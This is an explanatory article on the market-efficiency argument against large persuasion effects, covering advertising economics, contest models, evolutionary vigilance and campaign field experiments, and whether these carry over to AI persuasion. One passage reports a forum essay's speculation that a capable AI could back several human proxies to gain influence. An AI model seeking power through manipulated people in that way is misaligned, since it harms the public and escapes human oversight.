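# Market-efficiency arguments against large persuasion effects, and whether they apply to AI

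## The argument and the terms it uses

The market-efficiency argument is a reason to doubt that anybody can change other people's minds both cheaply and by much. In its everyday form, the argument is that if there were a cheap way to change minds, advertisers would already be using it. Companies and political campaigns have spent heavily on persuasion for generations, and the effects that researchers measure are mostly small. The argument's conclusion is that nobody has a cheap technique with large effects. Lately, people have also used the argument as a reason to expect that artificial intelligence won't be spectacularly persuasive either.

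Persuasion here means changing attitudes, votes, purchases or donations through communication, without force or payment. This excludes blackmail and bribery, although people who write about AI risk sometimes extend the word "superpersuasion" to include them.

The argument was common in 2018, during the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had boasted of swaying voters with messages matched to their personality traits ("psychographic targeting"). A sceptical article in Boing Boing (2018) pointed out that Amazon and the other big online retailers did not use psychographics, even though they offer the best pay and sell continuously rather than waiting four years between elections. It argued that they would have used the method if it worked, since scruples were unlikely to stop them. The article quoted Antonio García Martínez, who had worked on advertising at Facebook,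 making the same point in *Wired*. García Martínez also doubted the method on technical grounds, because it chained together two noisy guesses, one from personality to politics and another from personality to behaviour on Facebook.

The retailers did use retargeting, which means showing shoppers an advertisement for something they looked at and didn't buy. According to Boing Boing, retargeting raises the share of visitors who buy, but the share remains under 1%. If the argument is right, a modest gain like this is about what we should expect from a technique in general use.

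In online debates about AI, people usually base the argument on targeted advertising in general. Hardly any attempt to steer behaviour has had more data or optimization behind it, yet people still see advertisements for things they would never buy. If one of the big technology companies could target ads really well, the profit motive would push it to do so.

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the same industry. In a September 2018 statement on openparliament.ca (2018), a site that records the proceedings of Canada's Parliament, a speaker said that "Facebook makes $40 billion a year in revenue for a reason," and took the revenue as a sign that targeting is effective. The two views are less opposed than they look, because an advertisement that changes very few minds can still be worth buying if it costs little enough to show.

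### Four premises and a further step

Written out, the argument has four premises.

1. The demand premise: many well-funded actors would gain from changing minds cheaply.
2. The discovery premise: those actors would find techniques that work, and would know that they work.
3. The scaling premise: nothing such as cost, law, reputation or lack of access would stop them from using the techniques widely.
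4. The visibility premise: wide use would leave large effects that researchers could see, and they see none.

If all four are true, then no technique available to persuaders so far has been both cheap and powerful. Extending this conclusion to AI requires the carry-over step, a further inference that what held for past techniques will also hold for AI.

Few people dispute the demand premise. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a paper on AI and elections, report that $1.35 billion was spent on Google and Meta campaign advertisements during the 2024 US presidential election, and more than $15 billion on the whole election cycle. Commercial budgets are far larger. Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, put spending on digital advertising at roughly $400 billion in 2020. Barnes found no reliable estimate for propaganda but guessed that spending was tens of billions a year.

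But money doesn't guarantee competence, which makes the discovery premise more vulnerable. Barnes notes that an AI laboratory, DeepMind, built AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, even though the pharmaceutical industry is very big and had every reason to want one. An advertising industry with hundreds of billions to spend could similarly miss a technique that only a handful of organizations know how to build. Even if advertisers discover a method, the scaling premise can fail, for instance if the method breaks privacy law or drives customers away once they notice it.

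Barnes offers a rough check on the visibility premise. About 5% of Americans switched their leaning between the Republicans and the Democrats from 2011 to 2017. If brief exposure to the right message could have a large effect, one would expect more people to switch after seeing an especially persuasive piece of media. This check is better than looking at election totals, because two powerful campaigns pulling in opposite directions could move many people each way and leave the totals flat. It is still not conclusive, because two strong messages that reach the same voter might cancel out and change neither figure. Only an experiment that varies one side's messages and leaves the other side's unchanged can distinguish weak persuasion from strong persuasion by both sides that cancels out.

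A company is unlikely to be keeping a powerful persuasion technique secret, because it would want to use the technique to sell more, and a large increase in sales would be hard to hide. This argument is weaker for an intelligence agency, which has no sales figures to publish and might want to influence only a few people.

The conclusion is also narrower than people tend to make it. It rules out techniques that are both cheap and powerful, but not techniques that are powerful and expensive. Barnes suspects that friends and partners affect people's views much more than media do, though good data are hard to find, and nobody can buy that kind of influence on a large scale. Experiments on getting people to vote show the same trade-off. *Persuasion*, a survey of the economic evidence by DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), reports on a 1998 experiment in New Haven in which canvassers visited some households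 and others got cards in the post. Among people whom the canvassers reached and who would otherwise have stayed at home, the visit brought about 16% to the polls. The figure for the cards was about 1%. A visit also takes more resources, because a paid or volunteer canvasser has to spend several minutes on it, while a card needs only a stamp.

So a counterexample to the argument has to be a technique that was strong and also took few resources to use. Those resource needs can change. If a method has stayed rare because it takes up human time, which is how Barnes sees personal conversation, then a machine that supplies the time changes whether the method is worth using, without any discovery in psychology.

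The carry-over step therefore needs separate treatment, and writers differ in how confidently they take it. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, raise it as a possibility. They observe that people have long built careers and industries around refining persuasion, so language models might add almost nothing. They suggest this could happen either because the models fail to improve on the best messages people can write, or because content produced for both sides cancels out. AI would be a mediocre persuader in the first case, but in the second it could be an excellent one that everybody has. Jones and Bergen leave the matter open and then list many reasons why language models could be unusually persuasive.

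Simon and Altay take the step with more confidence. They argue from the small effects of campaigns and commercial advertising that AI will not upend elections, and they describe mass persuasion as inherently hard "regardless of the tools employed". Simon stood by this conclusion after newer experiments found AI systems persuasive, writing in Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that political views remain notoriously difficult to shift. A forum essay of April 2026, *Reviewing the Evidence on Psychological Manipulation by Bots*, reviews human manipulation from sales tricks to cults and finds most claims of expert manipulation overblown. It expresses doubt that "hyper-persuasion" by AI poses much of a danger for now, a more cautious claim than Simon and Altay's because it is limited to the present.

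One can accept that persuasion has a weak record without accepting that this record carries over to AI. Barnes took roughly this position in 2021. Barnes granted that nobody had a clear example of an easy and scalable way to influence people, but gave a 15% chance that a very strong form of AI persuasion would arrive at least a year before AI that can plan strategically over long periods. With persuasion that strong, about half of the people who talked to the system would come away trusting it over their other sources of information. Barnes called the probabilities "very made-up".

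### The comparison with financial markets

The argument is modeled on the efficient-market hypothesis in finance, the claim that the prices of widely traded assets already reflect the information available to traders. If a share sells for $10 when public information implies that it is worth $12, traders competing for the profit will buy it and push the price up until the bargain disappears. An easy profit in plain view therefore usually has a catch, because otherwise someone would probably have taken it already. Under the hypothesis, prices can be wrong for a while, but easy profits don't stay available for long.

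A persuasive technique is like an underpriced share when it changes minds for less than the change is worth to whoever pays for it. Buying the share reduces the bargain directly by raising the price, whereas the technique loses its advantage when rivals copy it or audiences grow wary.

*Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recounts a conversation about AI in which the author's friend relied on this second mechanism. The friend argued that there is "mostly an efficient market for power" and that people adapt to new tricks in a way that software does not, so society pushes back against anyone who starts to gain too much influence. The author agreed that something like this market has existed, but said it has repeatedly failed in times of crisis to contain political geniuses such as Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon. The author added that a capable AI could back several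 human proxies at once and shift its effort to whichever made progress.

The examples are weak objections to the market-efficiency argument. None of these men had an easy method that another politician could have copied, and the author concedes that Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opening. The examples do show that rare, enormous gains are possible even when easy gains are not. The argument is therefore less reassuring to someone who worries mainly about a single catastrophic case than to someone who worries about the average voter.

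Market efficiency concerns opportunities that are already available, which is an important limit on applying the comparison with finance to AI. An investor in 1900 could have argued soundly that the stock exchange held no easy profits, but would have learned nothing from this about the future value of aircraft. Similarly, the fact that advertisers in 2010 had no cheap and powerful technique is good evidence about the techniques of that time, but very little evidence about a program that can argue fluently with a million people at once, because nobody had such a program to try.

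The carry-over step therefore has to rest on something besides market efficiency, most obviously a claim about audiences. If persuasion fails because people ignore most messages and distrust the rest, then a better messenger may not help much. Simon and Altay's reasons are largely of this sort. The market argument is also gradually beginning to apply to modern chatbots directly, because they have been on public sale for several years. How far it applies depends on how long persuaders take to discover what chatbots can do and to adopt them.

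### The argument from evolution

Another argument, from biology, has a similar conclusion, and people often conflate the two. Barnes argues briefly that our ancestors probably faced strong selection for manipulating others and for resisting manipulation, so there shouldn't be many easy ways for an untrusted party to change what people do in important matters.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has developed this argument at length. In an interview for Leapsmag's *In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible?*, Mercier traced it to "Epistemic Vigilance", a 2010 paper with Dan Sperber and others, and to the idea that a creature anyone could manipulate would be in major trouble. In *Not Born Yesterday*, Mercier (2020) argues that people have mechanisms of "open vigilance", which weigh cues about the speaker and the message to guard against harmful beliefs while leaving people open to good evidence.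 *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (Mercier, 2021) argues more specifically that people reject a message that clashes with their prior beliefs unless its source has earned their trust or offers good arguments.

Those exceptions are large. The theory gives no reason to think that a trusted adviser or somebody with sound arguments would have trouble changing minds. Barnes likewise limits the claim to short interactions with parties people don't trust.

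The evolutionary argument does not depend on advertisers. If advertising agencies had never run a competent test and had no idea which of their methods worked, the discovery premise would be false and the market argument would fail, but evolved vigilance would be just as strong. If evolution had left a weakness that only moving pictures can exploit, the evolutionary argument would fail on that point, because selection would have had no chance to remove the weakness. The market argument would still apply, since advertisers have had television for generations and had every reason to find the weakness.

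Mercier also appeals to the record of persuasion, arguing that virtually all attempts at mass persuasion fail, including those of advertisers. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of *Not Born Yesterday* objects to using this record as evidence about evolution. The reviewer argues that humans did not evolve among competing strangers who sent them frequent messages through mass media, so whether propaganda sways citizens of a modern state has little bearing on how persuasive or deceptive abilities evolved. But the reviewer accepts that the record supports a simpler claim, that people aren't swayed by just any signal. That seems right, and the visibility premise needs only that claim.

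Another version of the argument concerns the persuader. A commenter on *Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do* reasoned that skill at persuasion has long affected reproductive success, while skill at mathematics has not. Human minds are therefore probably already very good at persuasion, and AI should surpass people in mathematics much sooner than in persuasion. The commenter then had doubts, because language models already write good legal arguments and persuasive forum comments. Even if the reasoning is correct and human persuaders are hard to beat, people could still be easy to persuade.

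### How researchers measure persuasion

Whether an effect counts as small depends on what the researcher divided by what. A made-up campaign is enough to define the usual measures.

The campaign has a list of 200,000 voters. It randomly assigns half of them to receive online advertisements and the other half to a comparison group that receives none. The advertisements reach 50,000 of the 100,000 people assigned to get them, and each person reached sees them 20 times. Each showing is called an impression. Advertisers pay per thousand impressions, and the price here is $20. Afterwards, 50.2% of the assigned group support the candidate, compared with 50.0% of the comparison group.

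| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of assignment | 50.2% − 50.0% | 0.2 percentage points (pp) |
| Effect of exposure | 0.2 pp ÷ 0.5 | 0.4 pp |
| Advertising bill | 1,000,000 impressions at $20 per thousand | $20,000 |
| Net supporters gained | 0.2% of 100,000 | 200 |
| Cost per vote | $20,000 ÷ 200 | $100 |

A percentage point (pp) is the unit for a change in a share, so a move from 50% to 53% is 3 pp. The effect of assignment is the change among everyone a campaign tries to reach, including those it fails to reach. The effect of exposure is the change among the people it did reach, and calculating it assumes that the advertisements did nothing to anyone who never saw them and that nobody in the comparison group saw them. The two effects can differ widely. In the New Haven experiment, assignment to canvassing raised turnout from 44.8% to 47.2%, or 2.4 pp, but canvassers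 contacted only 27% of the households on their list, so the effect per household contacted was nearly 9 pp.

The $100 is an average over the whole budget. The marginal effect is what another $20,000 would bring, and it could well be smaller, since much of the money would go on showing the advertisement to people who had already seen it twenty times.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow prefer a measure that they call the persuasion rate, the percentage of people who change their behaviour among those who received the message and were not already persuaded:

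*f* = 100 × (*y*T − *y*C) / (*e*T − *e*C) × 1 / (1 − *y*0)

Here *y*T and *y*C are the shares of the treated and comparison groups who do what the persuader wants, *e*T and *e*C are the shares who received the message, and *y*0 is the share who would have done it with no message. For the made-up campaign this gives 100 × 0.002 / 0.5 × 1 / 0.5, or 0.8%. In their own example, a mailing raises turnout by 1 pp, but only 10% of the group received it and 80% would have voted anyway, so the persuasion rate is 50%. A small effect on the whole group can therefore come from a message that persuades half of the people who received it and would not otherwise have voted. Anyone who infers weak persuasion from a small effect has to check how many people received the message.

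Many studies ask for a rating instead of a yes or no, and report the change in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely the answers are spread. If ratings of a candidate on a scale from 0 to 100 have an SD of 25 points, an advertisement that raises the average by 1 point has an effect of 0.04 SD. Using SD allows comparisons between studies with different scales. *Reviewing the Evidence on Psychological Manipulation by Bots* cites an average effect of 0.89 SD across 125 conformity experiments of the type Solomon Asch made famous, in which a participant hears other people give a plainly wrong answer before giving their own. That would be about 22 points on the candidate scale. But these experiments measure a group's effect on answers given on the spot, so they are weak evidence of lasting changes of mind.

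With 100,000 people in each group, chance alone will often produce a gap of around 0.2 pp, so the made-up campaign could not tell from its own experiment whether the advertisements did anything. But an effect of 5 pp would be unmistakable. Although experiments of this size are bad at confirming small effects, they are very good at excluding the large ones that the visibility premise is about.

The type of experiment matters as much as the unit. In a survey experiment, researchers recruit participants, have them watch or discuss a message, and usually ask for their opinions straight afterwards. Nearly everyone in the treated group gets the message. In a field experiment, people encounter the message in ordinary life, where they may be distracted or miss it entirely. The same advertisement can therefore appear much more persuasive in a survey experiment than in a field experiment, even if neither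 study is wrong.

John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) helps explain the difference. For a message to change a person's opinion, the person must first receive it, which requires taking it in and not just having it on the screen, and then accept it. The chance of a change is the chance of receiving the message multiplied by the chance of accepting it once received. A survey experiment mostly measures acceptance, while a field experiment measures the product. In the made-up campaign, rewriting the advertisement to double its effect on those who saw it would raise the effect of assignment from 0.2 pp to 0.4 pp. Showing the original advertisement to everybody on the list would produce the same increase.

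Zaller also argued that people who are more likely to receive a message are less likely to accept it. People who follow politics closely receive the most messages, but they know enough to reject those that conflict with their existing leanings. People who ignore politics would accept more, but they receive few. Moderately attentive voters can therefore be the most likely to change their minds. For example, if attentive voters receive 90% of messages and accept 1% of those, inattentive voters receive 10% and accept 10%, and moderately attentive voters receive 50% and accept 5%, then the chance that a message changes a voter's mind is 0.9% for the attentive, 1% for the inattentive and 2.5% for the moderately attentive.

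## What competition implies about the size of persuasion effects

The visibility premise is that a powerful technique in wide use would have large effects that researchers could measure. Whether researchers would find large effects depends on how much of the technique persuaders buy. Most studies take the quantity of advertising as given and measure its effect, but as DellaVigna and Gentzkow point out, persuaders in a market choose the quantity. They buy more of a technique that works better, and each further purchase usually does less than the one before. If they keep buying until the next purchase is barely worth its price, a researcher who measures the effect of that purchase may find a tiny effect even when the technique is powerful.

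### When an advertiser stops spending

Suppose a firm earns a margin of $40 on each sale, meaning the price minus the cost of making the item. It gains from another dollar of advertising as long as that dollar brings in more than a fortieth of a sale. A firm that wants the largest possible profit therefore spends until

margin × extra sales per extra dollar = 1

This rule applies however persuasive the advertisements are. If a sale earns the firm a margin of $40 and advertising costs $20 per thousand impressions, the firm stops when 2,000 more impressions bring one more sale. If the margin were $4,000, it would continue until one more sale took 200,000 impressions. Competition should therefore make marginal effects smallest where a changed mind is worth the most.

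Levy and Simon, in *A generalization that makes useful the dorfman–steiner theorem with respect to advertising*, call the one-period version of this rule trivial and extend it to advertising whose effects are delayed. Because of such delays, an advertisement that pays for itself over a year can look like a loss in an experiment that counts only the first month's sales.

To see what happens when a technique improves, suppose advertising produces *S* = *k*√*a* sales, where *a* is spending in dollars and *k* is the strength of the technique. The square root means that returns diminish as spending rises. *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell, 2003) traces the usual explanation for diminishing returns to the economist Edward Chamberlin, who argued in 1933 that extra advertising does less once it has reached the most responsive buyers. With a $40 margin per sale, profit is 40*k*√*a* −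 *a*, which peaks where 20*k*/√*a* = 1. The most profitable budget is therefore *a* = 400*k*², which produces 20*k*² sales.

| In a market of 100,000 people | *k* = 10 | *k* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising budget | $40,000 | $160,000 |
| Sales from advertising | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Cost per sale | $20 | $20 |
| Extra sales from a further $1,000 | about 25 | about 25 |
| Profit after advertising | $40,000 | $160,000 |
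| Share of people who buy because of the advertising | 2% | 8% |

The second technique is twice as strong, but the cost per sale is the same. If the firm had kept its budget at $40,000 after the improvement, it would have made 4,000 sales at $10 each, and the next dollar would have returned $2. Because the firm can see that return, it spends more until the advantage is gone. The stronger technique therefore raises total spending and total sales but leaves the effect per dollar unchanged.

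So two competent experiments on the same firm could give very different impressions. Adding $1,000 of advertising produces about 25 extra sales with either technique. Switching off all the advertising for a random half of the market produces a gap of 2 percentage points with the weaker technique and 8 with the stronger one. The visibility premise is wrong for the first experiment, though reasonable for the second. Firms have most reason to avoid the second, because the better their advertising works, the more profit they lose by turning it off.

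The equal cost per sale doesn't depend on the square root. If sales are proportional to spending raised to some other power *b*, the cost per sale at the best budget is *b* times the margin, whatever *k* is. Here *b* is the advertising elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when advertising rises by 1%. Wright's *A new theorem for optimizing the advertising budget* turns this result into a rule for managers, which is to spend gross profit multiplied by the advertising elasticity. In the example with *k* = 10, gross profit is $80,000 and the elasticity is 0.5, which gives $40,000 again. Wright reports a mean elasticity of 0.11 from a meta-analysis and advises a firm that knows nothing else to spend 11% of gross profit on advertising.

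Real firms also make sales that don't depend on advertising. If the firm has 10,000 such sales, its best budgets are still $40,000 and $160,000, but these are now 8% and 22% of its gross profit. A stronger technique does raise the share of gross profit that such a firm spends on advertising, so its budget is some evidence of the technique's persuasive power, even though the effect of the last dollar is not.

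### Prices as well as budgets

A firm also chooses its price, and in 1954 Robert Dorfman and Peter Steiner worked out the best price and the best advertising budget together. In Bagwell's presentation, a monopolist sets a price *P* and buys *A* advertisements at κ dollars each, and customers buy a quantity *D*. Write *c* for the cost of making one more unit and ε*P* for the price elasticity, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. The best price satisfies (*P* − *c*)/*P* = 1/ε*P*. The best quantity of advertising is the one at which the last advertisement brings in just enough margin to pay for itself. Combining the two conditions gives

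κ*A* / *PD* = ε*A* / ε*P*

where ε*A* is the advertising elasticity. In words, the share of revenue that a firm spends on advertising should equal the advertising elasticity divided by the price elasticity. If the firm in the example charges $100 for something that costs $60 to make, its price elasticity must be 2.5, and the formula gives 0.5/2.5, or 20% of revenue. That is $40,000 out of $200,000 with the weaker technique and $160,000 out of $800,000 with the stronger.

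A large advertising budget can mean that customers respond strongly to advertising, or merely that they respond weakly to price. Bagwell notes that a firm whose customers already care little about price has a high margin, and so more reason to advertise. This can explain why heavy advertising and high markups occur together, which economists once took as a sign that advertising makes customers less sensitive to price.

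Persuasion can also affect the price. *Flexible Demand Manipulation* (Dai and Koh, 2024) models a monopolist who can spend money to raise people's willingness to pay for a product. Before any advertising, willingness to pay is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the best price is 0.5. If advertising has to raise everyone's willingness to pay by the same amount, the best price rises to 4/7 (about 0.57). If the monopolist can choose a different increase for each person at the same cost, it raises people who fall short of the price exactly to it, and the best price is about 0.82. This is a theoretical result, not a measurement of any real advertiser, but it means that a study counting only purchases could understate how much a precisely targeted technique had changed what people want.

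### Rivals with the same technique

The argument so far has assumed that the firm has no competitors. The economist Alfred Marshall called repetitive advertising "combative" when it seems only to take buyers from a rival. Election campaigns are a fairly pure case, since one candidate's gain is another's loss.

The standard model is a contest devised by Gordon Tullock. Two rivals spend *x* and *y* on winning a prize worth *V*, and the chance that the first one wins is

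*x*^*r* / (*x*^*r* + *y*^*r*)

The exponent *r* measures how strongly the outcome responds to spending, so it represents persuasive power. A side that outspends its rival two to one wins 53% of the time if *r* is 0.2 and 67% of the time if *r* is 1. In *The theory of contests*, Corchón uses the *r* = 1 version to describe two parties advertising for votes.

Each side keeps spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings. When both sides spend the same amount *x*, another dollar from one side raises its chance of winning by *r*/(4*x*), so they stop at *x* = *rV*/4. With a prize of $100 million and *r* = 0.2, each spends $5 million. If *r* is 1, persuasion is far more powerful and each side spends five times as much, $25 million, but each still wins half the time. The marginal effect doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because in both, another $1 million from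 one side raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point.

The formula holds for *r* up to 2, at which point the two sides together spend the whole value of the prize. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) shows that beyond this point rivals choose their spending partly at random, and that their combined spending never exceeds the prize on average. The paper also discusses a laboratory test by Millner and Pratt, in which people competed for $8. With *r* = 1, the theory predicts that each person spends $2, and the average was $2.24. So people behave approximately as the model assumes when they know the rules and the stakes are small, though a campaign manager has to guess *r*.

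The waste grows with the number of rivals. In Corchón's formula, each of *n* equal rivals spends *r*(*n* − 1)*V*/*n*². With *r* = 1, two rivals together spend half the value of the prize, and ten rivals spend 90% of it.

In the model, competition hides persuasive power only when both sides have the same access to it. Suppose *r* is 1 and one side has a technique that makes each of its dollars as effective as three of its rival's. By the same steps, each side spends $18.75 million, and the side with the technique wins 75% of the time. A long run of close elections is therefore decent evidence that neither party has a large private advantage, but poor evidence that campaigning has little effect.

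Crowding may also explain a pattern in the experimental evidence. DellaVigna and Gentzkow concluded that persuasion works better on voters, donors and investors than on consumers. They suggested that consumers might face more competing messages, but did not test this.

### Where the gains go

When several advertisers share a better technique, the seller of the advertising space may collect most of the benefit. Online platforms sell much of their space by auction. If one impression in 2,000 brings a sale and a sale is worth $40, an advertiser can bid up to two cents per impression. If a new technique doubles the sales per impression, each impression becomes worth four cents to every advertiser who uses the technique, and if enough of them compete, the price rises to about four cents. The advertisements are then twice as persuasive, but each sale still costs about $40 in advertising, and the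 platform receives the extra money. An advertiser who alone had the technique would need to pay only slightly more than the two cents its rivals could bid, and would keep the rest of the four cents.

Large platforms do take much of the money. Search engines, social media and retail media (advertising sold by retailers) account for 66.4% of the world's advertising spending, according to *WARC forecasts social media ad spend gains 21.3% to $394.6bn in 2026* (Rijo, 2026). This fits the auction explanation, but it would also be true if advertisers had just followed people from newspapers and television to their phones.

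Audiences can eliminate the gains from a persuasion technique by learning to distrust it. *Markets for Rhetorical Services* (Barron and Powell, 2018) describes the case of Dr. Shoop's Restorative, a patent medicine that its makers promoted through mailed pamphlets full of false claims. The pamphlets sold a lot of tonic at first. Then customers learned that any firm could make such claims whatever its product was like, and as advertising multiplied they grew so sceptical that the American advertising market more or less collapsed. In Barron and Powell's model, this happens to techniques that mostly help bad products look good, because an audience that expects the technique discounts the message. A technique that mostly helps good products prove their worth can become more valuable as it spreads, since a seller who doesn't use it starts to look suspicious. A researcher who tests a deceptive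 technique after years of heavy use may therefore find that it barely works, even though it worked when it was new.

Competition also can't remove every opportunity, even in finance. In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed that a market cannot be perfectly efficient when information is costly. If prices already reflected everything anyone could find out, nobody would earn back the cost of research, so nobody would do any, and prices could not reflect what research would have found. Some mispricing has to remain so that the people who look for it can cover their costs.

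The same reasoning applies to persuasion, except that a technique may be worth discovering for an industry as a whole but not for any one firm. Suppose a $1 million experiment would uncover a technique worth $600,000 to each of 50 firms. Together they would gain $30 million, but no single firm has a reason to pay for the experiment, especially if the others can copy the result by watching its advertisements. An agency or a platform might run the experiment and sell the result, if it can stop its customers from passing it on. Easy copying spreads a known technique quickly, but it also weakens the incentive to find the next one. This reasoning also assumes that firms can measure their returns, which they often misjudge.

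### Total spending as evidence

Podnews' *Global advertising spend surges 11.9% to $1.34trn this year despite consumer caution* (2026) reports a forecast by WARC, a firm that tracks the advertising business. World output is somewhat more than $100 trillion a year, so advertising takes up about 1% of it. Firms would have little reason to spend that much if advertising did nothing, but they would spend far more of their revenue on it if it were close to irresistible.

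The growth rate is harder to interpret. An 11.9% rise in spending in a year is consistent with better targeting, since budgets quadruple in the worked example when strength doubles. But more time spent online, new advertisers or higher prices for the same attention would also raise spending.

Political spending seems harder to explain. In 1972 Tullock asked why American campaigns spent only about $200 million when hundreds of billions of dollars in public spending and regulatory costs were at stake. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) found the same puzzle three decades later. Candidates, parties and organizations raised about $3 billion for the 2000 elections, while the federal government spent $2 trillion that year. Campaign spending was about 0.04% of national income. The $15 billion that Simon and Altay report for the 2024 cycle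 is about 0.05% of the American economy, so the share has changed little.

One could read the puzzle as strong evidence that persuasion is weak. Presidential candidates spent just over $500 million in 2000. If the presidency was worth $100 billion to each side, a conservative assumption, Tullock's formula implies an *r* of only 0.01. Outspending the other side two to one would then raise the chance of winning from 50% to 50.2%.

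That calculation assumes that a campaign, like an investor, can raise as much money as the prize justifies, and Ansolabehere and colleagues give good reasons to think it can't. Most of the money in 2000 came from about 21 million individuals, who gave $115 each on average and could not expect a personal return. Ansolabehere and colleagues argue that people give to politics much as they give to charity, because they care about the cause or because a friend asked. In governor's races from 1976 to 2000, campaign spending rose roughly in step with personal income, and the size of the state's budget made no difference once income is taken into account.

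Companies had more to gain but still gave less than they could have. About 40% of the 500 largest American firms had no political action committee, through which a company or union collects donations and passes them to candidates. Only 4% of the committees' contributions to congressional candidates came near the legal limit of $10,000, so the law was not what stopped them from giving more. They gave little partly because contributions seem to have little influence on politicians already in office. Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed nearly 40 articles on how members of Congress vote, and in about three out of four cases, contributions had either no statistically significant effect or an effect in the wrong direction.

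A company could instead pay to persuade voters to elect friendly candidates. The paper cites estimates that another $100,000 in a typical House race moved the vote by no more than about 1 percentage point, an effect it describes as quite small. It also notes that a whole industry benefits when a friendly candidate wins, so each firm would rather let the others pay. This would cause some shortage of money in politics even if campaigning worked well, so the shortage is only modest evidence against powerful persuasion.

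### A limit on bargains

From competition alone, the market-efficiency argument can establish only an upper bound on unexploited gains. If many persuaders know about a technique and are free to use it, the last dollar spent on it shouldn't keep returning much more than a dollar, apart from whatever margin is needed to repay the cost of discovery. This doesn't limit how powerful persuasion can be. If *k* is 100 in the worked example, and the market is large enough to allow it, the firm spends $4 million on advertising to make 200,000 sales, still $20 per sale. A newcomer would find no easy profit there, even though the advertising had changed what 200,000 people bought.

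Ruling out powerful persuasion requires evidence about its total effects, or about persuaders who can't keep expanding their budgets until the gains run out. Political campaigns often can't, because their budgets depend on donations. If such a campaign finds a better technique but can't raise its spending to match, the improvement has to appear as more votes per dollar. An experiment on the campaign's advertising would detect that improvement, so elections are a better place than shops to test whether strong techniques exist.

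## Field experiments on political advertising and canvassing

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) gathered all the public studies they could find, 40 in total, that credibly measured how mail, phone calls, home visits, leaflets or advertising affected Americans' choice of candidate, and added nine of their own. Their best estimate of the average effect in general elections, where candidates of opposing parties face each other, is zero.

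American universities cannot legally intervene in candidate elections, so a real campaign or political group chose the voters and delivered the message in all of these studies. Clumsy messages written by academics therefore can't explain the results.

A meta-analysis averaged the results of the 40 existing studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Where possible, the figures are effects on people the campaign reached, not on everyone it tried to reach.

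| Setting | Average effect on the vote | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 pp | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, voters surveyed at once | 2.13 pp | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, voters surveyed later | −0.59 pp | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 pp | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 pp | 1.44 to 5.03 |

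The confidence interval is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. In the first row, the best guess is that a campaign persuades one voter in 800, and the upper end of the interval is one in 175. Only two of the 29 estimates behind that row are statistically significant, about as many as one would expect from chance and journals' mild preference for positive results. In one of those two, the candidate knocked on doors in person.

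The estimates in the other rows are less certain. Kalla and Broockman describe the effects in primaries as clear, but the pooled interval includes zero, so the evidence from ballot measures is stronger. The second row, on early contact, includes one study that found little effect from seven kinds of advertising. Without that study, the average rises to 3.16 pp, with an interval from 1.34 to 4.99.

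### Canvassing in 2015 and 2016

Face-to-face contact seemed the most likely to persuade voters, because it increases turnout the most. Eight earlier studies of personal contact close to a general election found an average effect of −2 percentage points, but they were too imprecise for that average to mean much. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran their own studies with Working America, a union-linked organization that sends paid canvassers door to door.

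The organization first invited voters by mail to take an online survey with dozens of questions on politics, society and culture, so that they would be unlikely to connect it with a later visit. Canvassers then visited those who responded. Whoever opened the door heard either the political message or an unrelated placebo message, and both groups later received another survey. The comparison includes only people who came to the door, so everyone in the treated group had a chance to hear the argument. In Zaller's terms, reception was close to certain, so a weak result must mean that few people accepted the message.

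The script was also mildly personal. The canvasser asked each voter which issue mattered most to them and which candidate they preferred, introduced the organization as independent of the parties, and then compared the candidates' records on the issue that voter had named.

In the experiments that measured opinion within two months of the 2016 election, the average effect was −0.005 SD, or about a quarter of a percentage point in the opposite direction from the one intended, give or take 2 pp. With earlier studies and some non-randomized comparisons included, the average effect of personal contact is 0.58 pp, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66. This is good evidence against large effects, but it doesn't rule out an effect of 1 pp.

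The canvassers were good at their job. In the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, the same organization raised support for its candidate by about 11 percentage points. In North Carolina in 2016, its visits raised turnout by nearly 2 percentage points, 43% more than such visits usually do. Kalla and Broockman estimate that canvassers in a general election win more votes by getting existing supporters to the polls than by trying to change people's minds.

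### Early effects that fade

Four studies in Kalla and Broockman's collection measured how the effects of early persuasion changed as the election approached, and three of them also repeated the same method close to election day. The table gives effects in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. The true effect probably lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

| Campaign | Early contact, surveyed at once | Early contact, surveyed later | Late contact |
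|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislature | 3.0 (1.0) | −0.7 (2.1) | 1.6 (2.2) |
| Television, governor of Texas | 5.4 (1.7) | −0.2 (1.4) | 1.2 (1.8) |
| Canvassing, US Senate in Ohio | 5.9 (2.4) | −0.2 (3.0) | −0.8 (2.1) |
| Canvassing, special election in Washington State | 5.8 (2.4) | 1.9 (3.4) | not measured |

All four methods worked at first, but by the later survey none had an effect distinguishable from zero. Each later estimate is too noisy to rule out a lasting effect, but all four follow the same pattern.

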